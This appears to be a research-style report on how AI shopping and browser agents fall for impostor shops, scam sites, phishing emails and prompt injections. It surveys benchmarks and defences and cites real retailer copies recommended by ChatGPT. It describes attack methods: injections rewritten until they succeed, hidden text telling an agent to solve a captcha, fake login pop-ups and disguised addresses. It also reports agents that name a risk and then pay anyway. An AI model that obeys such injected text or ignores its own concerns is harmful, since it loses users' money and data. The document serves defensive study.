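The buyers in these deals were agents running GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so newer models do confirm purchases of goods that don't exist. They had little information to judge by, since they couldn't inspect an item that came by post. The sellers lied about their goods under their own account names, which is fraud but not impersonation. If agents working for honest people under ordinary instructions already fail about one buyer in seven, a failed delivery is weak evidence that a criminal is involved.

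Ratings are the usual remedy on such markets, and Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested how well they work when GPT-4o runs both sides. With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented the quality of their goods. The researchers then let sellers attach a warrant, a sum of money that the seller forfeits if a buyer successfully challenges the claim:

seller's profit = price of the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − stake, if a challenge succeeds

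In an invented example, a good item sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, a bad one costs $2 to make, and the seller's stake is $9. An honest seller earns $4. A seller who passes off the bad item as good earns $8 if nobody objects, but loses the stake and ends up $1 down if somebody does. Warrants reduced lying in the simulation. Ratings should work even less well against an impostor, which starts with somebody else's reputation and can drop the name when complaints arrive. A stake still costs the impostor money, as long as it has to pay before selling and buyers' agents insist on a stake.

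### A fake deal at Christmas

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports the most recent test, in which nine AI models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. They bought an "obviously fake deal" 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did.

If the trips were split evenly, each model made 684, and the eight other than Claude Opus bought the deal about 42% of the time on average. Claude Opus never bought it, so its true rate on this test is very probably below 0.5%. In late 2026, then, the choice of model could still determine whether an agent fell for a bad offer regularly or hardly ever. Claude Opus might still fall for a better fake, since this one was meant to be obvious. The 37% figure also isn't a success rate for impostors, because a deal can be fake without anybody using a false name.

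Tests of models also leave out the rest of the product, such as its search tools, filters and approval steps. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that consumer shopping agents failed nearly half the time when Visa tested them on errands such as buying a television. Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse did best.

The user's instructions also affect which listing an agent chooses. In *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, Nordqvist (2026) describes a test of eight models in a simulated shop by Wadi and Ma of McGill University. They found the models less likely to choose the lowest unit price when the request was vague and looking at a product's details carried a cost. If agents skip details that would help them compare prices, they may also skip the page that names the company behind a shop.

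### Would a copy beat the original?

Most of these experiments used invented sellers or real products under their own names. The mock shop, the price-equivalent audit and the skincare tests show which features influence an agent's choice, but none tested a genuine shop against a copy with the same name.

The test results suggest that a copy could do well. In the skincare tests, a familiar name broke ties between equal products. If the agent accepts the copy's name, both listings have that advantage, so the agent has to choose on price, ratings and position. A fake shop can set any price because it never has to deliver. A 10% discount had little effect in the mock shop, where the eight products differed in many ways, but 7.3% was enough to make up for an unfamiliar name in the skincare tests, where everything else was the same. A copy is closer to the second case because it appears to offer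 the same shoe, with the same photographs.

Asking for a particular brand may not protect a user much against impostors. Besbes and colleagues asked seven models to buy an Otterbox phone cover or Colgate toothpaste from a page with only one product of that brand, and every model succeeded every time. But the models only had to find the brand name in a listing, and an impostor's listing would have included that name too.

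Other results suggest that agents may resist impostors. Claude responded badly to exaggerated claims, and an agent might be just as suspicious of a large discount on a well-known shoe. A new seller on a marketplace has no reviews, and in the mock shop even doubling the number of reviews swayed agents more than a 10% price cut. A fake website can invent its reviews, but its domain may be new to the agent, while the brand's real address probably appeared many times in the agent's training data. The mock shop didn't test whether a familiar address matters, because it showed agents no web addresses.

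Buecheler and colleagues' method would suit a direct test of how much the seller's identity matters to an agent. The experimenter would show an agent the real shop and a copy, ask for the brand by name, and lower the copy's price until the agent chose it half the time. If that took a 40% discount, the agent would be giving real weight to who the seller is. If the agent chose the copy half the time at equal prices, it couldn't tell the two apart, and a copy that was one dollar cheaper would probably win.

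## Do agents notice that a shop or login page is fake?

An agent that has chosen an impostor can still protect its user by stopping before it pays or logs in. Guardio tested this in 2025 with Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The testers had an AI website builder make a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt, opened the shop in Comet and told it to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet put the watch in the cart, filled in the user's saved address and card details, and placed the order without asking. In others it refused, or left the checkout to the user.

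In Guardio's bank-email test, Comet followed a link to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Google Safe Browsing, a blocklist that Comet and many other browsers use, had not flagged it. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports that Comet entered the username and password itself, but Guardio says only that Comet helped fill in the form.

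Neither scam relied on hidden instructions, so an ordinary fake was enough to fool Comet at least some of the time. Guardio didn't report how often Comet was fooled, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents already in use, found no safety evaluations or third-party tests of Comet that might have measured this.

### Six models on 363 scam sites

ScamWorld, a test that Wu and colleagues published in November 2026, provides better numbers. They collected 88,009 web addresses that victims, authorities and others had reported as scams, and recovered 9,152 complete pages. They chose 363 sites in 26 languages from these pages and rebuilt them on their own machines. The sites include fake shops, investment schemes, job offers and prize draws. The researchers also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way to test for false refusals.

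In each trial, an agent started on one of the sites with an ordinary request, such as buying an online course. It saw a screenshot, the web address, and a list of the text and buttons on the page. If the agent completed the final action, the trial counted as a deception, whatever the agent told the user afterwards. Six models each attempted 377 tasks on the scam sites, once per task.

The table shows how often each model completed the harmful action and, in the last column, how many of the legitimate tasks it finished.

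| Model | All scams | Posing as another brand | Goods that never arrive | Fake login or card form | Legitimate tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 12% | 16% | 6% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 13% | 24% | 8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 12% | 27% | 8% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 14% | 36% | 10% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 16% | 33% | 4% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 25% | 49% | 8% | 100% |

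GPT-5.6 Luna is probably less safe than it looks in this table. In 10% of its trials, it neither paid nor warned the user, mostly because it got stuck. It warned the user in 79% of trials, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5.

The brand column covers sites whose main warning sign was that they posed as another company at an address that company doesn't own. It is the closest measure of how agents respond to impostors. The average across the six models is about 15%, compared with 22% for all scams. In the invented example of a million errands, lowering the third chance from 25% to 15% would reduce the losses from 3,000 to 1,800.

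Scams that used their own brand name deceived agents more often than those that imitated a real company. The odds of deception were 2.4 times as high when a site had a plausible address that matched its own brand. A famous name may therefore help an impostor get chosen but make it easier to detect afterwards, perhaps because the model already has information about the real company.

Whether agents went ahead depended more on what the site asked for than on its name. They went ahead in 28% of trials where the final step was a payment, but in only 2% of those where it was handing over a password, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. (The table's figures for fake login and card forms are higher than 2% because they group sites by type of scam, not by final step.) Agents paid in 22% of trials even when the money went to a private individual.

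About half of the sites fooled none of the six models, and 13 fooled all of them. The most deceptive fifth accounted for 67% of the deceptions and succeeded about 75% of the time. Some of these sites probably did well by luck, since each model tried each task only once. But an attacker who can test pages privately would publish only the most deceptive ones, so the averages understate how often a well-tested impostor could succeed. In Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering*, Comet rejected a crude fake login page and its first two revisions but accepted the third revision.

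The real web may also be harder for agents than ScamWorld. Wu and colleagues made sure every scam site displayed a warning sign before the final action, and they had to add one themselves on about half of the sites. A fake shop on the real web may have nothing visibly wrong with it until the goods fail to arrive.

The agents in the test may also have looked worse than the products people use because they had no filters and no user to approve the payment. Most of the six are their makers' smaller, cheaper models. Larger ones may do better, as Claude Opus's perfect record on the fake Christmas deals suggests.

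### Agents that name the problem and pay anyway

Wu and colleagues also had the same models look around each site and say whether it was legitimate or a scam. The models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had fooled them during an errand. They wrongly labeled between 0% and 9% of the legitimate sites as scams.

The question may have been easier than it would be on the open web, because some kinds of fake seals and reviews appeared only on the scam sites. The models pointed to such signs on nearly every site in a sample of 80, but explained how the scam would take the user's money for only a third to a half of them. Still, other tests have found the same gap. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* reports that models that identify phishing pages almost perfectly when asked can still go through with the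 scam when acting as agents.

In 220 of the 492 deceptions in ScamWorld (45%), the agent named a specific risk and then went ahead anyway. One agent was booking a rental that required a $150 deposit to a private owner through Zelle, an American money-transfer service. It questioned the site's statement that the deposit would not count towards the rent, then paid. Another agent noted that it had to pay a fee of 200 roubles to withdraw a bonus of 100 roubles, and paid it.

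Wu and colleagues suggest that agents often read the user's request as permission. In 317 of 354 cases where an agent expressed some concern but was still deceived, it cited the request as its reason for continuing. Some agents treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. By contrast, in 1,230 of 1,700 trials that ended in a warning, agents said the user had not authorised the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

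The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers acknowledge that a model's stated reason for an action may not be its cause. If agents treated a budget as permission, those with an explicit budget should have gone ahead more often after raising a concern, but there is no clear sign that they did. Permission also can't explain why agents treated payments and passwords differently. After raising a concern, agents continued in 328 of 1,433 payment trials (23%) but in only 3 of 360 trials involving passwords, card details or wallets. They never submitted a password or code that the user had included in the instructions, even though including it was a clear form of permission. Training may have made these models more careful with passwords than with payments.

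Agents also did little to resolve their doubts. They opened a page such as the terms, reviews or contact details in only 13 of the 492 deceptions, and in 88 of the 1,700 trials that ended in a warning. Agents gave more than half of their warnings before going beyond the first page. One agent that was buying a course followed the small print to the terms, found a hidden subscription of $29 a month, and stopped before paying.

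### A one-sentence warning

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. They tested the warning on Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash. With it, the share of trials in which the agents were deceived fell from about 25% to between 1% and 2%. On payment tasks, the share fell from 34% to 2%.

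The warning sentence worked almost equally well whether or not the agent had noticed a problem without it. With the sentence added, agents alerted the user in 130 of the 132 cases where they had originally named a risk but been deceived anyway, and in 146 of the 155 where they had been deceived without naming one. So the sentence seems to have made agents both look harder and act on their concerns.

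Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no overall effect. With that notice, 77 cases changed from deception to warning, and 61 changed the other way. Much of this switching was probably chance, which would mean that the same model can decide differently about the same site from one run to the next, as Comet did with the fake Walmart.

The scam warning also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agents finished by 3 percentage points. If one task in 1,000 leads to a scam site, the warning would prevent 24 losses in 100,000 tasks and block about 3,000 legitimate purchases. That may be worthwhile if the user can finish a blocked purchase in a minute, but many people would probably turn the warning off. The 3-point figure is uncertain because it comes from five failures in 159 trials, four of them by Qwen.

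1Password, which sells a password manager, reports a similar improvement from a much longer warning. In its benchmark, every model made at least one critical mistake, such as leaking a password. Giving the models a 1,200-word security guide cut the total from 65 to 2.

None of these scams was written to fool an agent that had been warned. Attackers could test their scams on warned agents too, so warnings might help less once they become standard.

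### Do agents check the address?

An impostor can copy a shop's name, photographs and prices, but not its web address. Yet when Wu and colleagues hid the address from the agents, the deception rate rose by only 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Just 3.2% of the agents' warnings relied on the address alone. The researchers also allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to check other websites, and neither did so in 100 trials.

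These agents therefore judged sites almost entirely by the content of their pages. That worked fairly well in ScamWorld because the pages contained suspicious terms or claims. An exact copy of a real shop would contain neither, so the address might be the only clue. Hiding the address may have mattered more on the brand-impersonation sites than on the others, but the published result combines all the sites.

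In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to disguised addresses. They took the domains of known malicious sites and changed the parts of the address that a site's owner can choose freely. One method placed a famous domain at the beginning. An address that starts with www.google.com can still belong to somebody else, because ownership depends on the end of the site name, just before the first single slash. Another added reassuring words, such as a claim that the site was a popular delivery service.

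In tests with 61,845 disguised addresses, the 12 models' acceptance rates ranged from 32.9% to 99.9%. The models accepted 71.5% of the addresses with reassuring words, but only 60.9% of those that imitated a known domain. The researchers attribute this to the models having seen the real domains in training and sometimes noticing that the imitation's structure was wrong. Agents in ScamWorld also caught sites posing as known brands more often than other scams.

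The rates are a poor guide to current agents. The models tested were from the generation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and larger ones tended to do better. The requests also described the links as genuine, for instance by calling one the official page for tracking a parcel. When a disguise worked less than 10% of the time, the researchers used a program to improve it. They counted a trial as a successful attack if the model accepted the address in its text, even though no agent had opened the page.

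Kong and colleagues also trained a small model to screen addresses, using only 280 labelled examples. Training reduced the model's acceptance of malicious addresses by an average of 81 percentage points. That comparison covers only malicious addresses, so it doesn't show how many genuine ones the model would block.

### Passwords and personal data

ScamWorld's low rate for passwords and card details conflicts with the results of an earlier test called Scammer4U. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, by Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), gave agents a user's profile, including a social security number, a payment card and a password, and sent them to 91 fake sites. The table shows how often the most sensitive data reached the attacker under four levels of guidance.

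| Guidance | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.0% | 82.3% | 93.1% |
| One-line privacy reminder | 36.4% | 47.7% | 83.8% | 81.8% |
| Phishing checklist | 19.1% | 38.9% | 81.4% | 68.5% |
| Pause to reflect before submitting | 24.0% | 36.1% | 77.4% | 60.7% |

The two studies used different models and sites, so it is hard to tell why their results differ so much. Scammer4U's models are older, and some of its sites contained injected instructions, though a comparison of matched sites found no clear difference between ways of presenting them. The profile may also have mattered, since an agent given a social security number for a task has some reason to think the user wants it entered.

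Guidance helped less than in ScamWorld. At best, it lowered the average leak rate across the four models from 72.7% to 49.4%. That 23.3-point reduction was smaller than the 30-point minimum the researchers had set in advance as evidence against their claim that such prompts aren't enough. Guidance hardly affected Llama 4 Scout, so a warning that nearly solves the problem for one model may do little for another.

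Scammer4U also found that some agents recognised a scam and went ahead anyway. Under the strongest guidance, sensitive data leaked in 35.9% of the sessions in which the agent voiced suspicion and 66.1% of the other sessions. In some cases, the suspicion may have come too late. Llama 4 Scout wrote the sentence in the paper's title after submitting a social security number and card details.

Roy and colleagues report that the same agents leaked nothing on ten legitimate sites that asked for the same information. But they count a leak only when data reaches an attacker's server, and a legitimate site has no attacker. This result may follow from that definition, so it is weak evidence that the agents could tell real sites from fake ones.

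### Phishing emails

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested agents that manage an inbox and choose an action for each email. The researchers counted a phishing email as caught if the agent reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from it. They counted the agent as complying if it clicked a link, provided information or drafted an unsafe reply.

Six models caught every phishing email in a sample from public collections, several of which date from 2005 to 2008. Another model then wrote new emails and revised its approach according to how each agent responded. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still caught every email adapted to them. Qwen3.7-Plus caught none and complied with 83%. GPT-5.4 missed just over half but complied with only 9%, so an agent can fail to spot a phishing email without following its instructions. These percentages come from about a dozen emails per model.

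The researchers also tested nine other models with a version of the attack that they hadn't adapted to any one model. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught at least 91% of the emails. The other four, mostly smaller or older models, caught less than 10% and complied with 45% to 91%. The safer models also raised many false alarms. GPT-5.6 reported 5 of the 9 genuine emails in the test, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported 4.

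Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 11 phishing emails in this test, but leaked sensitive data in more than half of the Scammer4U sessions in which it had no guidance. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since an agent that sorts email has to judge each message, while one that fills in a form can finish without judging the site. This could also explain why ScamWorld's models did much better when the researchers asked them directly about a site.

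The most successful emails appeared to continue work already under way, such as a software migration that the recipient was supposedly helping with. The agents caught appeals to authority and urgency more easily. When Tan and colleagues rewrote the general attack to rely on these appeals, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every email. In Scammer4U, countdown timers and similar pressure made no significant difference to leaks. Scams aimed at people often use urgency, so an old phishing email may work less well against an agent than a routine request would.

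### Do people do any better?

ScamWorld has no human baseline, and the closest test with people is old. *Perils of Internet fraud* (Grazioli and Jarvenpaa, 2000) had experienced internet users evaluate a real shop's website and a fraudulent imitation of it, and recorded whether they ordered a laptop. Most failed to detect the fraud. Even after decades of online shopping, only 18% of respondents to a survey by Norid, which runs Norway's .no domain, said they always check an online store's domain name (*1 in 5 state that they have been scammed online*).

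In a more recent study, *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each sorted 146 emails. They caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the genuine ones. The better models in AgentPhishing caught more phishing than these people did, but some also flagged a much larger share of genuine mail. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so their results are more comparable to models' answers to a direct question than to what an agent does during an errand.

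In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave people and agents the same tasks, but studied dark patterns (manipulative designs) instead of fraud. On 600 test pages, these designs succeeded against people in 31% of attempts and against six agents in 60% to 79%. False signs of popularity worked on people 18% of the time and on the agents 60% to 94% of the time. People had much less of an advantage against charges that a site added without asking, which succeeded 55% of the time against people and 50% of the time against the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3.

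Those agents ran on 2025 models, and more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, the opposite of what happened with the phishing emails. A pre-ticked box also differs from a fake shop because a careful buyer can untick it and still complete the purchase. With an impostor, the only safe choice is to abandon the purchase. Nobody has measured how often people and current agents do so on the same fake shops.

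## What do hidden instructions add to an impostor?

Most of the fake shops and login pages in the previous section didn't need to give agents any instructions. An impostor's maker can still add some by putting a prompt injection on the page or anywhere else the agent is likely to look.

### Why a web page can give orders

A language model reads the developer's rules, the user's request and the pages the agent has opened as one long sequence of text, and works out its next action from all of it. Markers show where each part begins, but only training teaches the model to treat the parts differently, and training doesn't always succeed. An ordinary database program is safer in this respect because it can receive a customer's name through a channel that never runs commands, so it treats a command typed into the name box as a name.

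Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that instructs an agent to forward a month of private messages. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the text and may forward the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them. Anthropic points out that any page, advertisement, embedded document or script in a browser can carry such text.

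In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described this attack and called it indirect prompt injection. People already knew that users could persuade a chatbot to break its rules. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could do something similar by leaving instructions in content that an application would fetch later. They demonstrated it on several systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

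Two benchmarks later measured the risk. AgentDojo (2024) gives an agent office tasks such as answering email, plants instructions in the data its tools return, and checks whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker's goal was met. WASP (2025) tests web agents in a similar way. The agents started to follow the planted instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, but reached the attacker's goal far less often.

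### How often do injections work now?

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from real websites. They started with pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and kept those that AI models judged to contain an instruction meant to divert an agent. Of the 38,675 injected pages in the final collection, 32,187 carry an injection found this way, with its wording unchanged. The rest come from an earlier benchmark.

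The researchers then gave seven models 1,024 tasks on such pages. Whenever an injection failed, a program analyzed what the agent had done, rewrote the injection and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns separate rewritten attacks meant to change the agent's answer from those meant to make it take an action, such as changing a file.

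| Model | Original injection | After rewriting | Rewritten, to change the answer | Rewritten, to cause an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
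| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

With the two most resistant models, an injection may do more to get an impostor shop recommended than to get it paid, because recommending the wrong shop would change the model's answer, while paying it would be an action.

Some of the increase comes simply from trying more often:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts. If p is 2% and n is 64, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 73%, even if the rewriting doesn't improve the injection. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are. VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a computer's graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The formula would give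 almost 100% for 200 attempts, so some of the scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

The program also stopped at its first success, so the table doesn't show how often that text would work on later visitors. A criminal can test this privately before publishing the text.

Other tests from 2026 found almost no risk for the best browser agents. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried hand-written injections on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 140 trials succeeded, which suggests a true success rate below 2.6%. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5 in a browser, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

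Both results have limits. Saban didn't optimise the injections against the models, and in a coding benchmark hand-written injections succeeded against the same two models up to 100% of the time. The safeguards around Opus 5 may have contributed to its score. In September Anthropic reported that browser attacks developed on an older model succeeded against more recent ones when additional safeguards were off.

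The differences between companies are also large. The security firm Gray Swan tested models with 1,804 attacks selected from public competitions. The attacks covered coding, tools and computer use, but not browsers. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Against most of the others, they succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. These figures come from Anthropic's own document, which leaves out models that the competitions had targeted.

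An injection copied from elsewhere will therefore usually fail against a current agent. An attacker who tunes the injection to a particular model may have a much better chance, but how much better is unknown for the newest products.

### Where an injection can help

An injection on an impostor's own page can't help an agent find the impostor, because the agent has to open the page before it can read the text. But an impostor's maker could leave an instruction in a comment on a popular site and wait for agents to read it. About a quarter of the injections in Chen and colleagues' collection were in sections that a site's users write. Few people seem to use them to promote impostors, since only 52 of the 38,675 injections spread phishing links and 65 tried to distort rankings or reviews.

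Suppose agents read such a comment on 10% of errands and follow it 3% of the times they read it. The comment would then lead agents to the impostor on another 0.3% of errands. In the report's invented example, an impostor already appears in 2% of candidate sets, so that share would rise to about 2.3%.

Injections that try to influence the agent's choice are more common. The collection has 2,191 of these "preference overrides", nearly 6% of the total. Earlier experiments showed that commands in tool descriptions can have the same purpose. When detectors read pages as Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), their detection rates fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for preference overrides and two other subtle kinds of injection, compared with 4 points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions.

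At the last stage, an injection can give the agent a reason to complete a step it should leave to its user. Guardio tested this with a fake message from a doctor's office containing a supposed link to blood test results. The link led to a captcha, a check meant to keep software out, where an agent should stop and ask its user for help. Invisible text on the page told the agent it was allowed to solve this captcha by clicking a button. The agent clicked, and the page downloaded a harmless file. A criminal could have used malware instead. Guardio gives no success rate, so the test shows only that the trick can work.

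Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trick in *LoginTrap*. They cloned 80 real web pages and added a pop-up with a login button, a close button and a sentence that presented logging in as necessary to continue. GPT-4o wrote a different sentence for each page without access to the user's request. The researchers accepted a sentence only if two test models, one of them warned about suspicious instructions, would click.

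The agents received 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding information on the page, along with invented personal data. They ran on four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, they clicked the fake login button in 93% of tasks and entered private data in 86%, so about 92% of the clicks led to a leak. Three differently designed agents running GPT-4o had an average leak rate of 79%. All four models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

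The main experiments varied the model and the agent's design but not the wording, so they don't show how many agents would have filled in a login box without the tailored sentence. The attack also doesn't depend on hiding text from people. A person would see the same pop-up and might well close it.

### Changing the task or fitting into it

The simplest prompt injections are meant to replace the user's task with the attacker's, but an impostor can leave the task unchanged. If the user asks for shoes and the agent buys them from a fake shop, the agent has done what it was told, but with the wrong seller.

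In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), a different team from ScamWorld's, tested AgentBait, an attack they describe as social engineering without prompt injection. It uses persuasion such as false authority, urgency or an extra step that seems to belong to the task. They built 500 tasks, including shopping, surveys and job applications, and ran them on five open-source agents that all used GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time.

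The researchers sorted the tasks by whether the page contradicted facts the agent already had, such as a company's real domain, and by whether the harmful action fitted the user's request.

| What the page wanted | Page contradicted known facts | Page fitted known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Something that conflicted with the request | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Something that seemed to be part of the request | 72.4% | 75.2% |
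| Something the user had asked for | 81.0% | Not tested |

The attacks worked best when the action they called for matched what the user wanted, even though the page contradicted something the agent knew. The study deliberately left out cases where the action matches the request and the page contradicts nothing, because its definition of manipulation excludes them. But a good impostor falls into this group, since the agent has no fact that exposes it and no unusual action to question.

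A smaller experiment tested how much the persuasive text adds. The agents had to sign up for a course, and the form ended with a harmful extra step. Even without any persuasive text, they completed that step 55% of the time. Adding a sentence that presented the step as part of registration for the same course raised the rate to 78.4%, while a sentence about a different course lowered it to 48.4%. The percentages suggest only about a dozen trials per agent for each version.

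### Which defences help against an impostor that gives no orders?

Filters look for injected commands before the agent acts on a page. Chen and colleagues trained a small filter, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pairs of pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. On raw web pages, it caught about 98% of injections and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, which had no special training for the task, caught about 97% but flagged 14% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of clean pages but caught about 80% of injections. BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because its training and test pages came from the same collection.

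Such a filter does little against a fake shop without hidden commands, because the shop looks like the clean example in a pair.

A model can recognise an injection and still obey it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the injection when asked to classify the page. The agents in ScamWorld had a similar gap between what they could recognise and what they did.

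Developers also train models on data with planted commands, so that they learn to ignore instructions in outside content and carry on with the user's task. Saban found that the browser agents' resistance came from the models, not from the instructions their developers had added, so training of some kind seems to work. But an agent can't ignore the seller's name, price and returns policy, because it needs them to do its job, and those details are where an impostor lies.

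A stricter approach separates planning from untrusted content. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone. Another, which can't use tools, reads outside content only to fill in blanks such as a price or an address. Rules limit where each piece of data may go.

For the running shoes, the plan might be to find shops that sell the brand, compare prices in the right size and pay the cheapest shop if it charges under $120. A hidden command couldn't add a step to this plan, but the fake shop could still supply the brand's name and a price of $89, and the system would pay it as planned. Allowing payments only to approved sellers would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which sellers to approve.

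Separate planning should do better against LoginTrap, because logging in wasn't part of the plan. That protection weakens if the agent can revise its plan when a site appears to require a login, and many real sites do require one.

Checks on actions are more promising because they don't depend on finding a command. Wu and colleagues built one called Supervisor, which compares each page with the facts the agent has and each action with what the user asked for. It reduced AgentBait's success rate by 78.1% on average, and the share of ordinary tasks the agents finished fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. Adding safety advice to the agent's instructions was the least effective defence they compared.

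Supervisor still needs a fact to compare the page with. In many of the tests, the researchers had supplied one, such as the official domain. Even with such a fact, Supervisor could miss the conflict. In one case, it approved a page that offered an extra 30% off, although the agent had been told that authorised sellers never discount Apple products.

### Are both failures to judge the source?

Injections and impostors are arguably the same problem, because in both cases the agent gives a stranger's text more weight than it deserves. It obeys an injection as if the user had written it, and believes an impostor as if the real company had. An agent that kept track of who wrote every sentence might resist both. LoginTrap's pop-up is also hard to classify as one or the other, because it is partly an order and partly a false claim.

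Suppose the fake shoe shop's page contains a claim that it is the brand's official store and, in hidden text, an instruction for agents to pay without comparing other shops. An agent with perfect records of where text came from would label both as written by whoever owns the domain.

That label is enough for the agent to reject the instruction, whether the domain's owner is the brand or a criminal, because no shop has the right to stop a customer's agent from comparing prices. But the agent can't tell from the label whether the store is official. The real store could publish the same sentence, and its label would also name the domain's owner. The agent has to look beyond the page to find out whether the domain belongs to the brand.

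So the objection is right that both failures involve the source. But to resist an injection, the agent only has to know that the text didn't come from its user, while resisting an impostor requires knowing who the seller really is.

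## Have real attackers used such impostors?

In most experiments so far, researchers played the attacker. Real criminals also run fake shops and publish malicious tools, and AI systems have passed both on to users. It is less clear whether anyone built these fakes to target AI systems. Each case therefore needs three checks: whether the attacker targeted agents or people, whether anyone has documented a loss, and whether the source sells a remedy. The last check matters because security companies, which make money when customers worry, reported many of these cases.

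### Copies of two British retailers

In June 2026, The Guardian and Ask Silver, a British scam-checking service, reported that ChatGPT was recommending copies of the websites of Russell & Bromley, which sold shoes and handbags, and Dunelm, which sells homeware. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* that fake shops appeared in ChatGPT's answer to a request for "popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags".

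Russell & Bromley had become insolvent in January, and the retailer Next had absorbed it. The brand no longer had its own website, but people were still looking for it, so a copy had no genuine site to compete with. (That can't explain the Dunelm copies, because Dunelm is still trading.)

*‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a joint press release from National Trading Standards and Ask Silver, lists five of the fake addresses. Three add a word such as "london" or "officials" to Russell & Bromley's name, one only adds hyphens, and one misspells Dunelm. The fake shops took payment for goods that never arrived, and AI recommendations were bringing them "hundreds of visitors per day". The release doesn't state how Ask Silver measured the visits or how many visitors bought anything.

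### Was ChatGPT poisoned?

National Trading Standards, a public enforcement body, states as fact that criminals are "poisoning" AI models. If so, they were targeting the AI system itself. But if ChatGPT only repeated web search results, they may have built the shops to target only people.

Poisoning means planting documents in the data a model learns from, before anyone asks it a question. The release's only evidence is a laboratory paper in which Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that an attacker may need only a small number of documents, even for a large model. So poisoning may be feasible, but a 2025 paper can't show that it happened to Russell & Bromley in 2026. Anna Jones of Ask Silver was more cautious and told The Guardian only that poisoning was possible.

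Search is the simpler explanation. According to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*, the fake sites appeared as linked sources in the answer, as pages do when ChatGPT has just looked them up. Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Are Being Hijacked by Scammers* reports that the company then removed the sites from its search index. That stops a search from finding a page, but it wouldn't erase anything a model had learned in training. The timing also fits search better, because criminals who wanted to exploit the missing website had about five months to get documents into the training data of a model that was already in public use by June.

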